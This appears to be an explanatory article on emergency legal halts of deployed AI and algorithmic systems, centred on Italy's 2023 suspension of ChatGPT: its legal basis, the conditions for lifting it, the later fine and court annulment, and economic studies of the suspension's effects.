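# Emergency legal halts of deployed AI systems and what they achieved

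## What counts as an emergency legal halt

An emergency legal halt is a binding order by a court or public authority that stops a deployed AI system, or part of one, at once or within days. Since 2012, courts, privacy regulators, transport agencies and ministries have ordered halts to AI and algorithmic systems in use, from benefit formulas and police cameras to ChatGPT and, in June 2026, two of the most capable models from the AI company Anthropic.

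Italy's order against ChatGPT and the Dutch judgment on SyRI are both called halts, but only the Italian order, which came much faster, was an emergency measure. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*), and within a day or so Italian users could no longer reach the chatbot. In the Netherlands, a coalition of civil society groups sued the state on 27 March 2018 over SyRI, a government system that linked personal records to flag people for possible welfare and tax fraud. The court gave its judgment on 5 February 2020, more than 22 months later.

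### What the term leaves out

A fine alone leaves the system running. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a regulator may fine a company "in addition to, or instead of" ordering it to change or stop what it does. A fine can come long after an order. In the ChatGPT case, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) followed the urgent order by 19 months. Fines get more attention because they can reach 4 percent of a company's global turnover, but IAPP's *Cease processing orders under the GDPR* argues that an order to stop may hurt a company just as much or more. This seems plausible for a company whose product consists of processing data.

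A final ban stops the system, but only after the authority has finished establishing the facts, and the operator usually has no list of steps that would lift it. A voluntary withdrawal involves no order at all. The two can be hard to tell apart from a legal halt, because the operator nearly always has to shut the system off itself. OpenAI itself blocked the Italian users, but this counts as a legal halt because the company was responding to a binding order. A company that withdraws a feature after bad press falls outside the definition, even if fear of an order helped to persuade it. So does a moratorium on future purchases, because a city that promises to buy no more face recognition cameras may keep using the ones it has.

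The Hague District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020) was a final judgment at first instance. It ruled that the legal provisions behind SyRI had no binding effect because they breached the right to private life, and it dismissed the claimants' other requests. The government lost its legal basis for running the system, which in practice is close to an order to stop. Press reports confuse this kind of judgment with other kinds of halt. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) described it as an order to stop using the system, and The Next Web's *Court orders moratorium on black box AI that detects welfare fraud* (2020) called it a moratorium.

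Several other famous halts of government algorithms were also final judgments. They belong in the comparison because they show how long a system can keep running while a court hears the whole case, which is the delay that emergency powers exist to avoid. They also show what a court decides after hearing both sides in full, which gives some idea of what an authority gives up when it acts within days.

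### Six working parts

Every halt has a trigger, a legal power, a scope, a point of enforcement, a release condition and some form of review. Most disagreements about whether a halt "worked" are about one of these.

The trigger is the event or complaint that prompts the authority to act. In Italy, it was a data breach on 20 March 2023. *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (AGI, 2023) reported that the breach exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information.

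The legal power is the rule that allows the order, and it determines which harms count. A privacy regulator may have many concerns about a chatbot, but it has to find a fault in how personal data is handled. The Garante found four: OpenAI gave people no proper notice, had no legal basis for training on their data, produced inaccurate information about them and did not check users' ages. The leak that prompted the inquiry was not among them. The event that triggers an inquiry often differs from the legal grounds for the order, and in those cases a company can fix the legal faults without addressing that event.

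An order's scope is what it switches off, which can be a feature, a use, access for a group of users or a territory, or the whole system. The point of enforcement is where someone has to act for the order to take effect. This may be at the company's own servers, an app store or a network provider, or with an official who must stop reading the system's output. If the company controls every copy of its system, the order needs only that company's cooperation. Once other people hold copies, the authority has to find them too.

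The release condition is what the operator must do to get the halt lifted. The Garante would suspend its order if OpenAI adopted a set of measures by 30 April 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). The measures included a public notice about data use, tools for objecting to that use and an age gate. The service returned on 28 April, according to DataGuidance's *Italy* (2023). A halt is short when the company can meet the conditions by adding web pages and a button, and this one would have lasted much longer if the Garante had demanded proof that the model no longer produced false statements about people.

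Review limits the authority's power to order a halt. The Garante's president signed the Italian order alone, under an urgent procedure, and Il Foglio (2023) explained that the order would lapse unless the full four-member board confirmed it within a month. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the board confirmed it on 8 April. The GDPR also requires member states to give the company an effective remedy in court.

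### How a judge can act on incomplete evidence

An interim measure is an order that applies until the case is decided. Before granting one, a court usually asks whether the claimant is likely to prove a legal breach, whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair later, and whether the claimant's interests would suffer more without the order than the defendant's would with it. US federal courts call such an order a preliminary injunction and also consider the public interest separately.

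*University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), a U.S. Supreme Court case, is the classic explanation of why courts can order a halt before the evidence is complete. Walter Camenisch, a deaf graduate student, had won a preliminary injunction requiring his university to pay for a sign-language interpreter. The Court said that such an order serves only to preserve the parties' positions until trial. Because this aim is limited and the need is often urgent, judges can use less formal procedures and less complete evidence than a trial requires. Their findings do not bind the trial court, and a finding that the claimant is likely to win does not decide the case. The claimant may have to post a bond, which is money to protect the defendant if the order later proves wrong.

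The same case shows the weakness in this idea. By the time the appeal court ruled, the university had paid for the interpreter and Camenisch had graduated, so nobody could undo the order and the only remaining dispute was over who should pay. Interim orders against AI systems can become final in effect in the same way. Users cannot get back a month without a service, and a company may rebuild its product to get back online long before any court rules on whether it had to. Even so, the law treats the question as open. The Supreme Court held in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (SCOTUSblog, 2025) that claimants who win only a preliminary injunction before their case becomes moot are not the prevailing party when they seek attorney's fees under a federal civil rights law.

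The U.S. Supreme Court showed how high the bar is in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), which also concerned a technology in daily use. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California because they believed it injured whales and dolphins. A lower court ordered the Navy to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship, compared with the Navy's own limit of 200 yards. The Supreme Court struck out the wider zone. It held that claimants must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. It added that the Navy's need to train against submarines would have outweighed even a likely injury to the animals.

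Two features of that ruling matter for AI. First, the requirement that harm be "likely" fits badly with a harm that would be enormous but is unlikely to happen. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale on which a very strong legal case can make up for a lower likelihood of harm, but the majority's wording gives judges less room. Second, the claimants' underlying claim was only that the Navy had to write an environmental impact statement, yet they wanted its exercises stopped in the meantime. The Court saw no basis for that, given the credible threat to national security. Many complaints about algorithms are similar, in that an agency skipped an assessment or a company omitted a notice, and the claimant wants the system turned off until the omission is fixed.

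### The European privacy powers

Regulators do not have to pass the courts' test because their powers come from statute. For AI services, the GDPR has supplied the most important of these powers. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national privacy regulator impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". A temporary order covering some people's data is a provisional limitation. The article applies to a chatbot that takes questions from Italians, even though it does not mention AI, because the chatbot must process their data to serve them. The Italian order was based on this article and was to last until the Garante finished its investigation.

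Each national regulator can use the power on its own territory, but when a company's processing crosses borders, Article 56 makes the regulator in the country of its main or only EU establishment the lead authority. For Facebook and WhatsApp, that is the Irish regulator. The rule does not cover public bodies, so a police force or benefits agency answers to its own national regulator. It also does not cover companies with no establishment in the EU, which can face a separate order from every national regulator.

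The lead authority has to send a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who get four weeks to object. If it revises the draft, they get another two weeks. Unresolved objections go to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national regulators. The EDPB has a month to decide, plus another month if the case is complex and two more weeks if it still has no decision. These time limits apply only once a draft exists, and the GDPR sets no fixed deadline for writing one.

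Article 66 of the GDPR lets a regulator skip the usual procedure and adopt provisional measures immediately if, in exceptional circumstances, it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. These measures are binding only in the regulator's own territory and last at most three months. If the regulator wants permanent measures, it can ask the Board for an urgent decision, which the Board should adopt within two weeks by simple majority.

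The first attempt to follow this route through to final measures failed. After WhatsApp changed its terms, Hamburg's regulator banned Facebook on 10 May 2021 from using the data of WhatsApp users in Germany for its own purposes (JD Supra). Hamburg then asked the EDPB for final measures. The EDPB (2021) thought breaches highly likely for some of the purposes at issue, but it could not tell with certainty what Facebook was doing with the data. It also saw no urgency, because the new terms had much the same problems as the old ones. It asked the Irish regulator to investigate instead. Under this reasoning, the longer a regulator tolerates a practice, the harder it becomes to call the practice an emergency.

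EFDPO's *EDPB publishes urgent binding decision regarding Meta* describes a three-month ban, adopted on 14 July 2023 and valid only in Norway, on behavioural advertising that Meta justified by contract or legitimate interest. On 26 September, the Norwegian regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. The EDPB's *Urgent Binding Decision 01/2023* (2023) is dated 27 October, and the Irish regulator also issued its own decision in the matter. The urgent procedure therefore took more than three months from the first national order to a decision at European level.

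The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) will require a regulator, from 2 April 2027, to send its request at least four weeks before its provisional measures expire. If the Board calls for final measures, the regulator it addresses must adopt them before the provisional measures expire. The regulation will also presume that a case is urgent if a regulator has warned the lead authority that people need protection and the lead authority then misses an extended deadline for its draft.

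### Measuring a halt

Six measures make it possible to compare a privacy order with a court judgment or a suspended permit. Each has a trap in it.

| Measure | What it counts | The trap |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use | How long the system had been running when the order came | Years in operation can hide light use: the Hague court knew of only five SyRI projects under the law it reviewed |
| Response time | From the triggering event or complaint to the order | Slow-building problems have no obvious starting date |
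| Time to effect | From the order to the moment the system actually stopped | An order can bind on one day and the system stop on another |
| Scope | The feature, use, group of users, territory or whole system that went off | A national block leaves the same system running next door |
| Duration | From the stop to the system's return, if it returns | A short halt can mean fast repairs or easy conditions |
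| Lasting change | What still differs in the system or the law after the halt | The operator may have planned the change anyway |

None of the six is a measure of harm. If a system stopped within a day, the order was effective in one sense, but that does not show that it prevented any injuries, which is harder to determine.

Sometimes the injury has already happened. The ChatGPT leak occurred ten days before the Italian order, and switching the service off could not make the leaked conversations private again. The Hague court declined to order the state to destroy the personal data it had collected through SyRI. In other cases, nobody knows how much injury lay ahead. An interim order is based on a prediction, and in the Hamburg case the Board could not even establish which processing was taking place, so no one could have measured how much injury the ban prevented.

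Users may also get around a halt or replace the halted system. People who lose access to a chatbot can disguise their location or use a rival's, and an agency that loses one fraud model can go back to another way of matching records. If the substitute is equally risky, the halt has moved the harm somewhere else. The halt may also cause damage, as the Navy argued about its lost training, which reduces its net benefit.

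To show that an order prevented harm, researchers need to count the harm itself, such as wrongful benefit cuts, crashes or leaked records, before and after the stop. They also need to compare the change with what happened in similar places where the system stayed on, because harm can fall for reasons unrelated to the order.

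## Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. By March 2023, about 1.8 million people in Italy were using it each month. ChatGPT had been public for 120 days when the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023. It had no establishment in the EU, so no lead authority was in charge.

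### A small breach and a broad order

For nine hours on 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), the decision in which the Italian regulator later fined OpenAI, reports that the breach affected 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers active in those hours, including up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. On 23 March it reported the breach to the Irish regulator, because it was about to set up an Irish subsidiary. It assumed that the Irish regulator would tell other regulators, but the Garante learned of the breach from the press.

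The Garante's president signed the order, Decision 112, on 30 March, ten days after the breach. The press release, reproduced in CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, mentions the breach, but the order does not. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* gives the order's text in two machine translations. The order refers only to wide media coverage of how ChatGPT works, then lists the four faults, which concern notice, legal basis, accuracy and age checks. All four dated from the launch, so the response time would be four months if counted from then.

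The missing age check was also the Garante's reason for applying the halt to the data of everyone in Italy, since OpenAI could not tell children from adults. OpenAI's terms reserved ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, but nothing stopped younger children from signing up, and the Garante thought the chatbot could give them answers quite unsuitable for their age. OpenAI could have faced criminal and administrative penalties if it disobeyed the order. It had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and to offer any defence.

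OpenAI reacted much sooner. The Verge's *Italian regulators order ChatGPT ban over alleged violation of data privacy laws* quotes the company's statement: "We have disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy". Liguori and Foco record that it also told the Garante at once that it was willing to cooperate. Carlo Blengino, whose analysis Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian mailing list, dated the order's effect to 31 March, so the order took about a day to have an effect.

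Blocking Italian users may not have fully satisfied Decision 112, which covered the data of all people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT but whose names and writings were in the training data. OpenAI continued to offer the model trained on this data in other countries. The Garante did not raise this issue when it set its conditions for lifting the halt.

### Nine conditions

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, four days after the order. Its top managers spoke with the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and OpenAI asked the Garante to revoke the halt in letters on 6 and 7 April, but the board confirmed it on 8 April. On 11 April the board set nine conditions in Decision 114 and promised to suspend the halt once OpenAI had met the first seven. On 28 April, two days before the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had met them, and the service returned that day. If the block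 began on 31 March, it lasted 28 days.

The responses in this table come from the Garante's 2024 decision.

| Condition | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A public notice explaining to users and non-users how training uses their data | 30 April | Published the information in its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. A tool for people in Italy, including non-users, to object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form for objections and deletion requests from Europe |
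| 3. A tool for correcting false output about a person, or deleting the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Replied that it was still researching correction, and took requests by email or through the same form |
| 4. A link to the notice that people can read before they register | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and in a window for existing users |
| 5. A new legal basis for training on users' data: consent or legitimate interest, not contract | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
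| 6. An easy way for users to object to training on their data | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7. An age gate that relies on the age people declare | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a declaration |
| 8. A plan for verifying ages | 31 May, working by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| 9. An information campaign in the Italian mass media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing them first |

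The Garante let ChatGPT return even though OpenAI had done less than the regulator asked. OpenAI had no working method for correcting inaccurate personal data. The Garante had also announced that new users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI's age gate instead blocked anyone who entered an age below 13 and admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed that a parent had agreed. The Garante later counted the gate in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine.

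Some of the changes had begun before the order. OpenAI told the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali that users had been able to refuse training on their chats since launch, first through customer support and from February 2023 through an online form. It had started to document its legal basis in January and had updated its privacy policy on 14 March. The halt most clearly benefited people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in April 2024 that non-users had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened.

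The Garante's order applied only in Italy, but it changed what OpenAI offered well beyond the country, perhaps because separate Italian forms would have been more trouble than European ones. Only the age verification system was limited to Italy. OpenAI made the form for objections and deletion available to users across Europe, although the Garante had required it only for people connecting from Italy. It also put the new notice and links on its public website.

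### After the service came back

Two conditions had deadlines after the service returned, when OpenAI had less to lose. But the Garante had reserved the right to take new urgent measures if the company carried out the required steps poorly or incompletely.

OpenAI kept to the timetable for age verification. On 31 May it sent a list of options, ranging from Italy's public digital identity system to credit card checks, and noted that European regulators had no common position. The Garante left the choice to the company. On 29 September, a day before the deadline, OpenAI said it had chosen Yoti. After a short trial it settled on three methods: a selfie that software uses to estimate the user's age, a scan of an identity document, or a card check with a 30 pence authorisation. Yoti passes OpenAI only a session number and the result, but the privacy order still led to a system in which Italians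 must show their face, an identity document or a bank card to another company before they can use the chatbot.

The information campaign went badly. On 15 May the newspaper *La Repubblica* published an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI bought space for educational notices there and in *La Stampa*. It also made a web page and proposed making a video with the Garante. On 18 May the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante replied that the newspaper and television plans fell below its expectations and would hardly reach the intended public, and it refused to let OpenAI use its logo. OpenAI later called the affair a misunderstanding and said it had no marketing staff at the time.

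### Training on personal data

The most consequential accusation was that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data. The company told the Garante that more than 99 percent of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It also said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needs it to learn how language works and to answer questions. If that kind of training is unlawful, a new privacy notice cannot make it lawful, and the remedy would have to apply to the model itself.

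The Garante never ruled on whether OpenAI could rely on legitimate interest to use people's data. This GDPR ground lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh people's rights. In April 2023 the Garante told OpenAI to choose between consent and legitimate interest, and reserved the right to check the choice later. In 2024 it found only that OpenAI could not prove it had identified any legal basis before the launch. It referred the question of legitimate interest to the Irish regulator, along with the complaint about inaccurate output. It also dropped a charge about children's consent, because OpenAI relied on its contract with users rather than on consent to provide the service.

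On 13 April 2023 the EDPB announced a task force on ChatGPT. Orlando (2023) describes it as a consequence of the Italian order. The task force let regulators share information and coordinate, but it could not issue orders or fines, so any decision against OpenAI still had to come from a national authority.

### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment in the EU. The Garante continued its case and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, about 1.58 percent of the company's worldwide revenue for 2023.

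The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for the poor notices, the undocumented legal basis and the missing age checks. Another €5.68 million (38 percent) was for the information campaign, and €320,000 (about 2 percent) was for failing to report to Italy the March 2023 breach that had set off the halt. OpenAI argued that the infringements behind the €9 million had lasted only four months. The Garante gave this little weight because they had ended only when it issued its urgent order. It also ordered a new six-month media campaign.

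OpenAI challenged the decision in court in Rome. Filing the case automatically suspended the campaign order. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. The decision later disappeared from the Garante's website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). On 18 March 2026 the court annulled both the fine and the campaign order, according to Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). PPC Land reports that the full reasons became available on 28 May.

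OpenAI raised ten grounds, and the court decided only the first, which the law firm ADVANT Nctm summarizes as who had the authority to impose the penalty. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla started from the lead authority rule. The GDPR does not explicitly cover a company that acquires its first EU establishment while a national case is under way, so she turned to an opinion the EDPB adopted in July 2019. She treated the opinion as an authoritative guide, though it is not binding law.

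Under that opinion, a company that sets up in Europe during a case benefits from the lead authority system, and the case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already adopted a final decision. The court found that the Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully in January 2024, when OpenAI had no recognised establishment. Ireland's recognition came in February, before the Italian decision in November. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland from February onwards and therefore had no power to impose the fine.

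The Garante had argued that the transfer rule covers only continuing infringements. In its view, OpenAI's failure to report the breach was complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour reporting limit expired, and the other launch faults were complete on the day ChatGPT opened. It had already sent the continuing matters to Ireland. The Garante relied on a statement in the opinion that questions of changing authority arise "mainly" with continuing infringements. Judge Colla replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She read the sentence to mean that a change of establishment is more likely to occur during a long infringement.

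Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find this reasoning unpersuasive and warn of an enforcement gap when a product launches. A company can enter the European market from abroad, break the rules in its first months, and then open an Irish office before any national regulator has finished its case. The company can still be held liable under the judgment, because the case should pass to Ireland rather than end, but the first regulator has little time to act. OpenAI obtained recognition ten and a half months after the halt, and the Garante took 19 months to reach its final decision.

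OpenAI incorporated its subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the halt, but the date on which it was recognised as an establishment mattered more. The Garante maintained that an establishment must be a real and lasting operation, and that formal registration is not enough. If the subsidiary had counted as an establishment from the start, Italy would have had to use the GDPR's exceptional urgency procedure, which has a three-month limit.

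The court did not rule on whether the 2023 halt was lawful. It described Decisions 112 and 114 as background, and OpenAI had asked it to annul only the fine and the campaign order of 2024. If anything, its reasoning supports the Garante's power to act in March 2023, since no other regulator was then in charge. It left some grounds undecided, including the dispute over the ninth condition. The court's history of the case mentions no separate challenge to the halt, so it seems no judge examined whether the matter was urgent.

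It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists a notice from the Garante about the judgment, no. 4153/2026.

### Whether the halt was justified

Supporters of the halt can point to how quickly OpenAI responded. Although it was a foreign company with no recognised EU office, it offered talks within four days and met seven conditions, at least formally, within a month. The fine took 19 months and did not stand. Nearly all the changes the Italian case brought to ChatGPT came from the halt and the conditions for lifting it.

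It is partly true that many of these changes were already under way and that most were notices and forms, as the opt-out for users shows. But the opt-out for non-users was new, and OpenAI told the Garante in 2024 that the regulator's directions had improved data protection in the models and that the added safeguards had become part of how the company works. OpenAI had good reason to say so if it hoped for a smaller fine, but the forms did exist.

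The case against the halt is that it shut down a whole service, causing some harm to Italian users and firms, over defects that OpenAI could repair while the service ran. Il Foglio called the decision the first of its kind and fairly disruptive. The Garante could also have used a milder GDPR power on 30 March. Article 58(2)(d) lets a regulator order a company to fix its processing by a deadline without stopping it, and the Garante used this power on 11 April to impose the nine conditions.

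The president signed the order alone on the ground that there was no time to convene the board. Blengino, as quoted by Benedetto, objected that the order never explained the urgency. This criticism seems fair, because the faults were four months old and OpenAI had fixed the bug behind the breach ten days earlier. The Garante's point about children explains the breadth of the order better than its timing. It is also hard to reconcile with the outcome, because the halt ended with an age check that any child could pass by typing a false date of birth.

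OpenAI and the Garante also disagreed about harm. OpenAI said it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their data rights between the launch and the halt, and concluded that users had presumably suffered no damage. The Garante replied that people who do not know a company is using their data cannot exercise any rights over it. Both statements can be true, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence either way.

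It is less clear whether a deadline alone would have worked. The closest evidence comes from the two conditions that fell due after the service returned. OpenAI met the age verification condition on time but failed to meet the campaign condition, and it faced a possible fine or new urgent order in both cases. The halt is easier to justify as a way to get a foreign company to negotiate than as protection against an immediate danger, even though the law allowed the president to sign alone only in cases of particular urgency.

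## Measured effects of the Italian suspension

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT gave economists a rare natural experiment on what happens when people suddenly lose an AI system they already use. Hardly anyone expected the order, it covered only one country, and the Garante's reasons were unrelated to how Italian firms were doing. Developers and companies elsewhere in Europe kept their access, so researchers could use them to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block.

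### How the comparisons work

Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change over the same days in other countries. Suppose that 24 of every 100 Italian developers posted code on a typical day before the block and 20 did after it, while the figure in France went from 26 to 25. Italy's figure fell by 4, but France's fell by 1 without losing ChatGPT, perhaps because Easter was near, so the estimated effect of the block is a fall of 3. This estimate is right only if Italy's figure would also have fallen by 1 without the block, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether the two countries' figures moved together before the block. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for a period without a block, when the result should be close to zero.

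Synthetic control compares Italy with a weighted mix of countries instead of a single neighbour, with the weights chosen so that the mix matched Italy before the event. Suppose a search index stood at 40 in Italy, 30 in Spain and 50 in Greece before the event. An equal mix of Spain and Greece also gives 40. If the mix then rises to 45 and Italy to 70, the estimated effect is 25. The estimate is more convincing if the mix tracked Italy for weeks before the event rather than matching it on a single day.

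### Three answers from GitHub

GitHub, a website where software developers store and share code, records the time of every public action, so researchers can follow developers' work day by day. Kreitmeir and Raschky published their first results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) while the block was still in force. They replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for four months.

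| Study | Developers | Comparison countries | Window in 2023 | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193, including 1,786 in Italy | Austria, France | 27–28 March against 3–4 April | Software releases down about 50 percent among developers who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | More than 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 27–30 March against 3–6 April | No significant change in overall output; a short-term gain for less experienced developers |
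| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 4 February to 26 May | Productivity down 6.4 percent during the block |

The first paper's headline finding was that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. Output here means releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On a typical day, about 2.4 percent of the developers who listed an organisation on their profile published a release, and the block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. Fewer than a thousand Italians in the sample listed an organisation, so the finding rests on about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. The margin of error is also very wide, from a fall of roughly 10 percent to one of roughly 90 percent.

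Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined total activity, code contributions and a broader measure of output, and found no significant change in any of them. Developers who listed no organisation showed no significant effect on any measure. In all, one of the eight tests gave a significant result. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck would be about one in three. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably lost time looking for ways round the block. That would fit the quick recovery, but GitHub data does not record what people did when they were not posting code.

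The 2024 version uses a much larger sample, adds Spain and covers twice as many days. It also records whether a developer did any productive work on a given day, instead of counting only releases, and splits developers by experience instead of by organisation. The 50 percent fall no longer appears in the results. The two versions conflict less than this suggests, because the broad measures in the first paper had not changed significantly either.

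Developers with accounts opened in 2017 or later were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes these developers proposed. More experienced developers closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests, treated in the study as routine work), though this result passes only a loose statistical test. Placebo tests on the previous week and on the week before Easter 2022 showed no similar pattern.

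Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners faulty code and that they could not spot the errors. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They also say ChatGPT may simply have distracted people. Either way, the finding concerns ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, so it is weak evidence of what developers would lose if a government blocked a coding model today.

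Bonabi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They measured productivity as the total number of new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code. It fell by 6.4 percent over the four weeks of the block, and by 8.7 percent in the first week. Among the newest quarter of accounts it fell by 15.2 percent over the four weeks, while more experienced developers showed no significant change.

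The study also measured skill acquisition and knowledge sharing. Skill acquisition, the number of programming languages a developer used for the first time, fell by 8.4 percent, a marginally significant result. Knowledge sharing, the number of code reviews, issue reports and discussions, did not change significantly during the block but rose 9.6 percent above its earlier level after ChatGPT came back. The paper presents this rise as a benefit of access, which is hard to accept. If ChatGPT helped developers review each other's code, reviews should have fallen during the block, and it is unclear why restoring the same tool would raise them above their earlier level. Only one of the four weeks after the block shows a significant rise by itself.

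Bonabi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the 2024 paper to their longer window, since software projects take weeks. The longer window cannot fully explain it, because their own estimate is largest in the first week, when the 2024 paper found no overall change. The two papers also use different comparison countries and different definitions of a beginner. The larger study, which measures how much people did, seems the better guide to the average effect, and it suggests a modest loss. It is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost. All three papers leave out private code, where much of the paid work happens.

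### Share prices and analysts

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the suspension's cost to companies. They matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in the EU and in the United Kingdom, and compared their share returns from 31 March to 28 April. Firms in information and professional services, whose work ChatGPT could most easily do or assist, did 8.7 percent worse in Italy than the comparison predicted. Other ways of defining exposure to ChatGPT gave similar figures. Smaller and younger firms also did worse than larger and older ones, which the researchers took as a sign that ChatGPT had been helping newcomers compete.

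This gap is a difference between groups of firms, and the Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction. More than half of the gap arose because shares in exposed firms elsewhere in Europe rose that month and those in Italian ones did not. The gap is also much too large to be explained by four weeks without a chatbot. A company valued at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6 percent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have expected further restrictions, or something else was depressing these shares.

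The exposed firms did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors stayed worried about regulation. That is possible, but an unrelated problem in Italian technology shares would have produced the same pattern. The researchers ruled out one alternative, that exposed Italian firms react more strongly to bad national news, because these firms did not underperform when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt in August 2022.

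In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu wrote, "No one asked the Italian regulatory agency to ban ChatGPT". He argued that regulators should first consult the public and weigh costs and benefits. His complaint about consultation is fair however share prices moved, but the prices are weak evidence that the halt did much damage to the Italian economy.

The evidence on financial analysts is stronger, because the researchers could compare analysts inside and outside Italy who covered the same company, and anything that happened to the company would affect both groups. In a sample of 177 analysts and 112 firms, the likelihood that an analyst in Italy issued any forecast for a firm in a given month fell by 10.9 percent relative to that of analysts abroad. The gap between the prices at which buyers and sellers were willing to trade Italian shares also widened, which usually means investors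 are less sure what a share is worth.

The later journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on these effects rather than on share prices. It also finds that forecasts became less accurate, and that the drop in forecasting was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause.

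*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with reviews of hotels in Germany and France, and found that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews people wrote on desktop devices. It is debatable whether hotels or their guests lose anything when people write fewer reviews with a chatbot's help.

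### How far the block leaked

An unknown number of Italians kept using ChatGPT during the suspension. Kreitmeir and Raschky used synthetic control to compare Italy with other EU countries. On 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52.2 points on a 0-to-100 index. The average rise over that working week was 20.6 points. Google scales the index to the search traffic in each country and period, so a 52.2-point rise does not mean that half of all Italian searches were about VPNs. The number of people using one type of connection to Tor, a network that conceals where users are, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

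Searches show interest in getting round the block, but they don't show whether people succeeded. The 2024 paper acknowledges having no daily figures on VPN use. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) found similar signs in 15,005 Italian-language posts on X, most of them hostile to the suspension, in which users shared ways round it. The sample included only posts that mentioned ChatGPT and at least one of ten keywords, two of which were "VPN" and "alternative", so it was bound to contain a good deal of talk about evasion. The title's description of bans as ineffective goes further than this evidence allows.

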